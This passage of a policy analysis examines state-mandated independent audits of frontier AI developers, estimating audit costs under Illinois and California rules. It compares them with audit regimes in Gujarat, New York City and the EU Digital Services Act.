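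Legislators removed the part of SB 813 that dealt most directly with the lack of standards. The July 2026 version of the bill would have created a seven-member commission to publish minimum standards for complying with state law and more demanding standards for safety. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have enough expertise to cover every use of AI. The enacted law has no commission, and the agency only has to identify existing standards, consult experts and report to the legislature. The Chamber's objection may have led legislators to drop the commission, but the timing alone does not prove it.

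Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called SB 813 a "first-in-the-nation framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The bill may encourage good evaluators to seek recognition, but without a mandate they will still depend on developers that want to be assessed.

The trade groups' opposition to these bills weakens their argument that the audit market was not ready. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies said that audits needed professional standards, independence rules and penalties for misconduct, but they opposed AB 1405, which included some of each. TechNet also opposed SB 813. The groups had specific objections, including duplicate whistleblower protections and conflicting state standards, so they may have been sincere. But legislators might have had to wait a long time for these groups to agree that the market was ready.

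California's measures will also come too late to prepare auditors for Illinois. The criteria for verification organizations are due on the day the Illinois audit duty begins, and the registry is due a year later.

### Europe's exception when no evaluator is available

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, including after release, unless they cannot find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but developers that follow the code are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Brundage and colleagues reported that, as of January 2026, many developers had signed but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

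The European rule calls for model evaluations, so it does not show that compliance audits are possible. It also adds to demand for the same specialists that Illinois auditors may want to hire. A developer subject to both the European and Illinois rules could ask one organization to do the evaluations and the audit, but the auditor would then be checking records of its own tests. AB 1405 would probably forbid that if the audit fell under California's rules.

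The exception keeps developers from violating the code because of a shortage they did not cause. It also gives them a reason to search half-heartedly or to define "qualified" so narrowly that nobody fits. How well it works depends on how much proof regulators demand that the search was genuine.

Illinois does not appear to have a similar exception. If every competent auditor turned Larkspur down in 2028, it could be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, even if it had offered a fair price. Legislators could fix this by letting a developer postpone its audit once if it showed the state which auditors it had approached and why each had refused. That would also give Illinois its first direct evidence of whether there are too few auditors, and whether they are turning down work because they lack staff, fear lawsuits or have conflicts of interest.

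## What an audit would cost

By a rough estimate, an audit of the kind Illinois requires would cost a developer about $2 million in audit fees, or about $4 million including the developer's staff time, security measures and state fees. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the total is less than 1 percent of annual revenue. The cost estimates are based on assumed hours and hourly rates. The fiscal analyses of the California bills cover only the cost of public bodies' work, and the opponents quoted in them call audits costly without giving a figure.

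### What the official estimates cover

SB 53 still had its audit clause when it reached the Assembly Committee on Appropriations in August 2025. The committee's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), reports that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that on eight staff and outside consultants. That money would have paid for enforcing most of the bill, including incident reports, investigations and lawsuits. Audits would probably have accounted for a small part of the total, because the department's audit work would have consisted mainly of reading a few short summaries a year from 2030. The analysis does not include estimates of auditors' fees or developers' own spending, which is normal for a committee that deals with public money.

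The estimate for SB 1047 was higher. Committee staff put the bill's fiscal impact at up to $10 million a year, according to *California Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Heats up AI Debate* (Gillmore, 2024). But the bill would also have created a state board to oversee frontier models, and the report gives no separate figure for the audits.

Industry groups did not estimate the cost of an audit either. Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), an analysis published by the California Chamber of Commerce, predicted that SB 1047 would cause substantial parts of the state's AI industry to close or leave. It attributed this to uncertainty about liability and did not mention audits.

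Latham & Watkins explains the Illinois audit's terms to clients but does not estimate its price. The firm expects few auditors to meet the law's requirements at first, which would tend to raise fees.

Fees may also vary widely between auditors. The California Board of Accountancy, which licenses the state's accountants, commented on an early version of the auditor registry. It expected inconsistency in who performed AI audits and how, and "significant differences and costs associated with the audit report" (quoted in Senate Committee on Appropriations, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2025).

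### The auditor's fee

The middle estimate in the previous section was 4,800 hours of work per audit. At $400 an hour, Larkspur, the fictional developer from earlier examples, would pay $1.92 million, or 0.38 percent of $500 million.

The $400 hourly rate is an assumption, but wages give a rough check. According to Encina Advisors, the average wage in the California research industry that includes OpenAI and Anthropic was $215,968 in 2023. Over 1,920 working hours, that is about $112 an hour. A $400 rate would leave $288 an hour for benefits, overhead, insurance, profit and the weeks when an auditor has no client. Specialists in frontier AI safety probably earn more than the industry average, so a firm might charge much more than $400 for them and less for junior accountants.

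The Illinois act does not expressly require an auditor to repeat a company's technical tests. If Larkspur's auditor also did this, and it doubled the hours, the fee would be $3.84 million, or 0.77 percent of $500 million. The table also shows the fee if the hourly rate doubles, and compares each fee with the spending thresholds in SB 1047.

| Assumptions | Fee | Share of $500 million in revenue | Share of a $100 million training run | Share of $10 million in fine-tuning |
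|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 hours at $400 | $1.92 million | 0.38% | 1.9% | 19% |
| 9,600 hours at $400 | $3.84 million | 0.77% | 3.8% | 38% |
| 9,600 hours at $800 | $7.68 million | 1.5% | 7.7% | 77% |

SB 1047 had no revenue threshold, so it could have covered a company with no sales, which would have had to pay its auditor out of investors' money. Encina Advisors complained that it was unclear whether expenses such as researchers' salaries or data counted toward the $100 million. The bill's final text counts only computing power, at average market prices for cloud computing. A developer at the threshold would therefore have spent more than $100 million in total on its model, so the audit would have been a smaller share of that total than the table suggests.

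SB 1047 would have required an audit every year, although a developer trains a model only once. Five audits at $1.92 million each would have cost $9.6 million, nearly a tenth of the cost of a $100 million training run. Retesting would also have been more likely than under the Illinois act, because SB 1047 would have required the auditor to judge whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

Companies that spent just over $10 million fine-tuning somebody else's model had the best reason to complain about the cost of an audit. Even a basic audit could have added 19 percent to their fine-tuning costs. A company with a single fine-tuned model might have needed fewer than 4,800 hours of auditing, but it would still have had to pay for an assessment of its security, its protocol and its internal controls.

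### Staff time and secure access

Larkspur's employees would have to collect records, answer questions and check the draft report for mistakes. If they spent as many hours on the audit as the auditors did, their time would cost about $540,000 at the industry's average wage. It would cost $1.25 million if they each earned $500,000 a year, which is possible for senior staff at a leading developer.

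The first audit would probably take the most staff time, because companies often have controls that nobody has written down. Latham & Watkins advises developers to compare the governance structures they built for California and New York with what Illinois requires. A developer that has already made this comparison would have less to prepare for the auditor.

Giving auditors secure access need not be expensive. Developers already have rules for outsiders who handle model weights or try to break a model's safeguards, and Latham & Watkins thinks companies can extend some of these rules to auditors fairly easily. Security restrictions could cost more by slowing the audit. If a ban on copying and note-taking made the audit take 25 percent longer, Larkspur would pay for another 1,200 hours, or $480,000.

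The risk of a leak is much harder to estimate. If a leaked document would cost Larkspur $1 billion in lost competitive advantage, and each annual audit had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing such a leak, the expected cost would be $1 million a year. With a 1-in-100 chance, it would be $10 million, far more than the auditor's fee. Nobody has good evidence for either probability. A developer can reduce the risk with strict security rules, but they would slow the audit.

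### Legal exposure from a bad report

The Illinois attorney general receives the audit report and can sue over the violation behind an adverse finding, but the finding itself carries no penalty. Nobody else can sue under the act, though shareholders or injured people could try to use a published report as evidence in a lawsuit under other laws.

Developers had more to fear from an audit under SB 1047. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the bill would have allowed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model with a computing cost of $100 million, those penalties could have reached $10 million and $30 million. The bill made how faithfully a developer had followed its protocol relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care, so an audit report on this would have been useful evidence.

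The developer would owe these penalties for breaking the law, so it would be misleading to count them as part of the price of an audit. The audit only makes the state more likely to find out about the violation. A company that follows its framework could save money, because a clean report might discourage an investigation.

The Illinois penalties also look low compared with the likely fee. A developer that ignored the audit duty would face at most $1 million for a first violation, while the audit in the example costs $1.92 million. Skipping the audit might therefore save money in the first year, but it would be a poor long-term plan, because the maximum penalty then rises to $3 million and the company would attract bad publicity. If retesting raised the fee to $3.84 million, however, even the higher penalty would be less than the fee.

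### What the state spends

Illinois passes its administrative costs on to large developers. California's Department of Justice expected to spend $2 million a year on SB 53. If Illinois spent the same amount and split it equally among eight companies, each would pay $250,000 a year. That would cover the state's work on the whole act, including the parts unrelated to audits.

With the higher estimate for staff time, Larkspur's total for a basic audit would be about $3.9 million:

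- $1.92 million for the auditor;
- $1.25 million for its own staff;
- $480,000 for the slower work that security rules cause;
- $250,000 in state fees.

This total is 0.78 percent of $500 million. If retesting doubled every cost except the state fees, the total would be about $7.6 million, or 1.5 percent. Neither total includes the risk of leaks or lawsuits.

A company with $500 million in revenue may be losing money, but it must also be able to afford to train a frontier model. In a letter supporting SB 53, the Secure AI Project and its allies wrote that the companies the bill covered were spending "hundreds of millions or billions of dollars" on training.

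A state that wanted to supervise the auditors would have to spend more. California estimated that its registry of AI auditors would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Eight audits at $1.92 million each would cost about $15.4 million, so the registry could cost a third to two-thirds as much as the audits. But the registry would also cover auditors of many other kinds of AI, so this comparison somewhat overstates the cost of supervising frontier AI auditors.

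### Costs under other audit rules

AB 1018, a different AI bill with an audit clause, would have regulated software that makes or assists important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or treat. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the University of California's health system expected the bill to cost it $42 million at the start and about $24 million a year after that. Those amounts included audits, staff training, administrative work and changes to its systems.

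The health system's annual figure is about six times Larkspur's $3.9 million, but much of the difference probably comes from the bill's scope. A hospital network may use many systems that affect patients and employees, and the State Water Board worried that the bill might even cover its Excel workbooks. The Illinois audit is much narrower. Organizations that would have to comply with a bill also have a reason to overestimate its cost, and the health system did not report audit costs separately.

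The same analysis offers some evidence that costs fall after the first years. The State Controller's Office expected to need $1.4 million in the first year of AB 1018 but only $761,000 a year from the third year onward. The forecast covers staffing for the whole bill, so it is only a rough guide to audit costs.

Two established systems are closer to the Illinois audit in form. US law requires many publicly traded companies to have an outside auditor examine their internal controls over financial reporting. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance.

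A frontier audit may need more hours than its narrow scope suggests. The auditor of a listed company examines its controls and accounts together, so what it learns about the company serves both jobs. An Illinois auditor may never have worked with the developer, and has no settled standard for how much evidence is enough. But a platform audit under the European law covers more subjects, including advertising and the handling of illegal content, so its total price could overstate what Illinois developers will pay.

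### Whether cost explains the removals

Cost alone is a poor explanation for why California dropped mandatory audits. Legislators had set the revenue threshold at $500 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Legislature's analysis of the September 2 text, written for the Assembly's final debate.

The analysis does not list an audit among the bill's requirements, so legislators had apparently removed the audit clause by September 2. They seem to have dropped it at about the same time as they exempted the companies least able to pay for an audit. The remaining companies would have had until 2030 to prepare.

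Saving public money is also an unlikely motive for removing the audit clause. The bill still contained the clause on August 20, when it was before the Assembly Committee on Appropriations, so the clause could have been removed there. But the committee's analysis did not list audits as a separate expense. The September analysis repeats the August figures for the Department of Justice without recalculating them, so it does not show whether removing audits saved anything.

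The cost argument is stronger in New York, where the bill had no revenue threshold when legislators deleted the audit clause in June 2025. A company with little income could have owed $1.92 million a year, or $3.84 million if the auditor had to retest its models. The cost concerns MultiState reported at the time were therefore reasonable. But legislators worried only about small companies could have limited the audit to large ones, as Illinois later did.

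The fee probably mattered little to the largest developers in any state. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend about 0.04 percent of it on the $3.9 million audit. It would have more reason to worry about leaks and about giving the attorney general evidence against it, because a revenue threshold reduces neither risk. Those worries could explain why such a company would oppose an audit it could easily afford, but there is no direct evidence that they led legislators to remove the clause in California or New York.

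## What mandated audits elsewhere have achieved

A large experiment in India found that outside audits can make companies behave better when the companies neither choose nor pay their auditors. Where companies did both, auditors often filed false reports. All four state audit clauses let the developer choose and pay its auditor.

New York City and the European Union have newer audit laws that cover technology, which let companies hire their own auditors. These auditors have found some violations, but there is little evidence so far that companies changed their conduct as a result.

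### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered factories with high pollution potential to commission a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and boiler smoke, and reports to the factory and the state pollution board. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement. They studied 473 factories in two industrial regions and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

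- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900 at the time.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

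The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges make unannounced repeats of some of those auditors' readings. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors reported 7 percent of factories above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 percent above it. The auditors placed 73 percent of factories in a narrow band just below the limit, while the colleges found 19 percent there. Across all the pollutants, the auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as legal.

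Many of these auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported. The factories said they paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly where the new rules applied. The false reports therefore came largely from the way factories hired and paid auditors, not from a few dishonest firms.

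About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than at those in the comparison group. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. The heaviest polluters made most of the cuts. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

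This pattern fits how the pollution board punished factories. It saved its harshest penalties for those far above the limit, and in the year before the study it had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the factories. An honest report was dangerous for a very dirty factory because the board was likely to act on it.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one mattered. Weaker evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped, since auditors under the new rules reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as the bonus began. Both groups of factories had to be audited, so the experiment also does not show whether the ordinary audits were better than none.

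The ordinary system failed even though Gujarat had several safeguards that Illinois lacks.

| | Gujarat's ordinary system | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | The factory | The developer |
| State certification of auditors | Yes, renewed every two years | No |
| Longest run with one client | Three years | No limit |
| Penalty for an inaccurate report | The auditor can lose its certification | None in the act |
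| Penalty for a client with no audit | Closure and loss of water and power | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| What the auditor checks against | Mostly numerical limits set by the state | Mostly the developer's own framework |

Illinois has some advantages over Gujarat. It bans results-based fees, which Duflo and colleagues do not list among Gujarat's safeguards, and it requires developers to publish a redacted report. Dozens of small audit firms in Gujarat also competed on price, whereas frontier developers will have few auditors to choose from and could easily pay for proper work. Gujarat's rate of false reporting is therefore a poor forecast for Illinois. But auditors in Illinois will have the same basic reason to please their clients, who decide whether to hire them again.

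Leniency would also be harder to prove in Illinois. The researchers caught Gujarat's auditors because someone else could measure the same pollution and check their readings. Larkspur, the fictional developer from earlier examples, broke three of its 60 commitments, and two auditors could disagree about whether it had substantially complied. An auditor that wanted to keep Larkspur as a client could choose the lenient verdict without inventing any facts, and no measurement would show that it had been dishonest.

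### Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to employers that rely heavily on automated tools for hiring or promotion decisions. They must commission an independent bias audit every year and post a summary. The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no passing score.

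Few employers have posted audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to job applicants from 13. It is unclear how many of the rest broke the law, because each employer decides whether its tool is covered. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), New York City's rules apply only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgment. An employer can avoid the audit by deciding that its recruiters have the final say.

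The audits that employers did post often reveal little about bias. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 83 percent of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Under the extreme assumption that all these applicants belonged to one group, the researchers calculated that 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. If these applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28 percent.

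Some auditors used made-up data, which the law allows when an employer has too few real records. In at least one case, the auditor tested the tool on randomly generated scores, which don't show how it treats real applicants. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company could post an audit that included few or none of its own hiring decisions.

Fifty-three percent of the audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8, so the results were not uniformly favorable to employers. Auditors had to publish these ratios even when they were unfavorable, which suggests that requiring specific numbers can limit an auditor's leniency. Auditors had more freedom in their overall verdicts. One auditor judged whether tools "passed", even for some tools where it lacked race or sex data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which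 that auditor had failed a tool.

The city's enforcement of the law did not make up for these weaknesses. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective". City officials had reviewed 32 posted audits and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. DLA Piper reports that officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75 percent of the calls never reached the right department.

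None of this research measured whether employers began to hire more fairly. The law may have led some to fix or abandon a biased tool without anyone recording it, so its effect on their conduct is unknown.

Illinois should have less trouble with companies that decide the law does not apply to them, because its revenue and computing power thresholds are more objective than the city's test and the state will publish a list of registered developers. Its auditors will also have a right to the developer's own records. The comptroller's findings are more worrying for Illinois, because they show that a regulator can fail to notice bad audits. Illinois officials will have only a handful of reports to read each year, which makes bad audits easier to spot, but the act does not require them to check the auditors' work.

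### Europe's audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act is the closest precedent for the Illinois audit, because it imposes new, loosely defined duties on a small number of large companies. It covers online platforms and search engines that about a tenth of the EU's population visits each month. These companies must assess and reduce the risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content. They must also hire an independent auditor every year, publish the report and respond to the auditor's recommendations.

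Auditors have been willing to report failures. In the first round, published in late 2024, 18 of 19 services received a negative overall opinion, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. Most of the failures were limited to particular duties. KPMG (2026), which audits some of these platforms, counted 11 percent of individual conclusions as negative in the first year and 6 percent in the second. The share of fully positive conclusions rose from 72 to 79 percent.

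Companies may have improved, but the figures could also reflect more lenient auditing. KPMG's categories add up to 100 percent in both years, so they seem to leave out duties on which auditors gave no conclusion, including some of the most important ones. Auditors from the large accounting firms generally declined to judge a platform's compliance with duties that the European Commission, which enforces the act against these companies, was already investigating. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists 14 provisions that the accounting firm EY skipped for Facebook and six that KPMG skipped for TikTok.

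The auditors said the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. Holznagel replies that the act contains no such exception and that an outside check matters most where regulators suspect a violation. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suggests that auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

Later events support the criticism. EY's first audit of Facebook gave no conclusion on parts of its duty to let users report illegal content. In December 2026, Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026) reported that Meta had to improve reporting on both Facebook and Instagram. KPMG's first audit of TikTok gave no conclusion on its duty to protect minors. In July 2026, the Commission accused TikTok of failing to meet the act's standards for protecting them, according to MediaPost's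 *TikTok Safety Policies For Minors Violate Digital Services Act* (2026).

Auditors also let companies define the standards. For example, the act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content but does not define "frequently." Meta set the threshold at seven violations in a year, after which Facebook would block the user for 24 hours. Under its contract with Meta, EY was not to interpret the law, and Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. But the reports made these definitions public, so outsiders could criticize them.

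In Europe, auditors chose this approach, although they could have interpreted the law themselves. In Illinois, the act itself creates a similar arrangement by letting developers write the frameworks that auditors check.

X, formerly Twitter, is the clearest example of the conflict of interest. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one in the first round to issue negative conclusions on how a platform assessed and reduced its risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on those duties, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which followed the accounting industry's guidance and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. X did not say that it had switched auditors over FTI's findings, but BDO's approach was easy to predict because BDO belonged to the group that issued the guidance.

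Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports by the end of 2025, only X and AliExpress had switched auditors. Most companies may tolerate criticism, or they may have had no reason to complain. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub still did not make the main change that EU officials wanted, which was to verify the age of every visitor. It again refused, arguing that this would threaten users' privacy and push them toward less safe sites.

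Other evidence on platforms' conduct is discouraging. In EPD's *The Digital Services Act*, two civil society groups compared the platforms' first two sets of published risk reports and found no meaningful change in how companies dealt with threats to elections and public debate. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over transparency duties, but it based the decision on its own investigation.

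Clearer standards may be improving the audits. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting children online, and Scott and Jahangir found that in their 2026 reports, most companies compared their practices with these guidelines. An auditor can now point to a specific measure that a company lacks. Illinois auditors have no official guidance of this kind.

Audits of fast-changing services also go out of date quickly. In the audit report that X (2025) published, the auditor warned that a finding of compliance may not hold for later periods because digital services can change quickly and significantly. The same warning would apply to frontier developers, which release new models several times a year. It matters less for an adherence audit, because records of what a company did in March remain valid evidence about March after the company replaces the model.

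The European system now covers at least one frontier developer directly. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026, so OpenAI will also have to commission these audits. They will examine the risks of ChatGPT as a public-facing service, not whether OpenAI follows its safety framework, but they should show how auditors assess an AI company before the first Illinois reports appear.

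### Which remedies the state clauses contain

None of the four state clauses assigns auditors at random, pays them from a common fund or requires back-checks of their work. SB 1047 and SB 53 would have penalized auditors, and only SB 1047 told a state agency to write rules for audits. The Illinois clause, the only one of the four that became law, neither penalizes auditors nor tells an agency to write audit rules.

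If the state assigned auditors, developers could not reward lenient ones with repeat business, even in a small market. If only four firms were qualified to audit Larkspur and one of them owned its shares, the state could choose at random among the other three. Larkspur could object to a conflict of interest but could not choose its auditor. It would still have some influence because evaluators such as METR depend on developers for voluntary access to unreleased models. A developer could punish a critical auditor by withholding that access for other projects.

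A common fund would be fairly easy to set up. Illinois already charges large developers a share of its administrative costs, and legislators could let the state collect audit fees the same way and pay the auditors. At least one large developer, Anthropic, has proposed public or pooled funding for evaluators. But a fund would do little unless auditors were also assigned to developers, who could otherwise look for the most lenient firm.

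Back-checks would be harder to carry over from pollution to AI, but not impossible. A second auditor could re-examine 12 of Larkspur's 60 commitments using the same records. This would show whether the first auditor had overlooked a missing test or accepted a manager's word without evidence. But the second auditor would need to see what the first had relied on, which could be difficult because Illinois lets developers restrict auditors' copying and note-taking. Back-checks also could not settle whether three broken commitments were "substantial" unless the state first defined the word.

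Accuracy bonuses have the same limitation. They could reward an auditor for correctly reporting whether a test took place, but not for correctly judging whether it was good enough, because there is no agreed answer to check that judgment against.

Heavier penalties for false reports could make auditors of AI companies as cautious as the European auditors, who declined to judge the most disputed duties, likely in part because they feared being contradicted. Penalties also achieve little unless someone checks the reports. Gujarat's auditors already risked losing their certification for inaccurate reports, yet false reports were common until back-checks made detection likely. SB 1047, which mostly punished intentional or reckless violations, would have been less likely to discourage honest judgments than SB 53, which penalized any violation, but neither bill provided for back-checks.

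### Whether audits give false assurance

Critics of mandatory audits argue that a bad audit can be worse than none, because people may stop questioning a company they believe an independent expert has approved. New York City's law provides some support for this. When it took effect, some news outlets reported that employers would have to prove their hiring software was free of racial and gender bias, although the law required them only to publish statistics. Gerchick and colleagues also found a software vendor that cited its audit as ensuring its tool was "not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

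Something similar could happen in Illinois, where some descriptions of the law already blur the difference between a compliance audit and a safety audit.

Gujarat's ordinary audits wasted money and effort, but they do not seem to have misled the regulator. The pollution board, the factories and the auditors all told researchers that the reports were unreliable, and the board, which did not rely on them, reviewed them mostly as a formality.

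Supporters of audits reply that companies' own statements can also mislead people. During FTI's audit of X, for example, the company said it had carried out a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but did not produce the assessment when asked. A reader of X's public documents could not have discovered this.

Self-written reports can also be accurate but uninformative. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), an analysis by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, concluded that the platforms' risk assessments were unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability. Many of those assessments were poor even though auditors had reviewed them, which weakens this evidence as an argument for audits.

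A weak audit can make a company's claims more credible without making them more accurate. Companies can also give false assurance through their own disclosures, but readers know that a company has an interest in praising itself and can discount what it says. They are less likely to discount a statement signed by an independent firm.

The harm this causes depends partly on what readers know about the audit's scope. A careful reader of a full Illinois report could tell if the auditor had not tested any models, but most people will read only the developer's summary. If Larkspur's summary said that independent experts had found its models safe, the state could probably treat that as misleading. The state would have a weaker case if the summary said only that Larkspur had "passed its independent safety audit", although many readers would take the two statements to mean the same thing.
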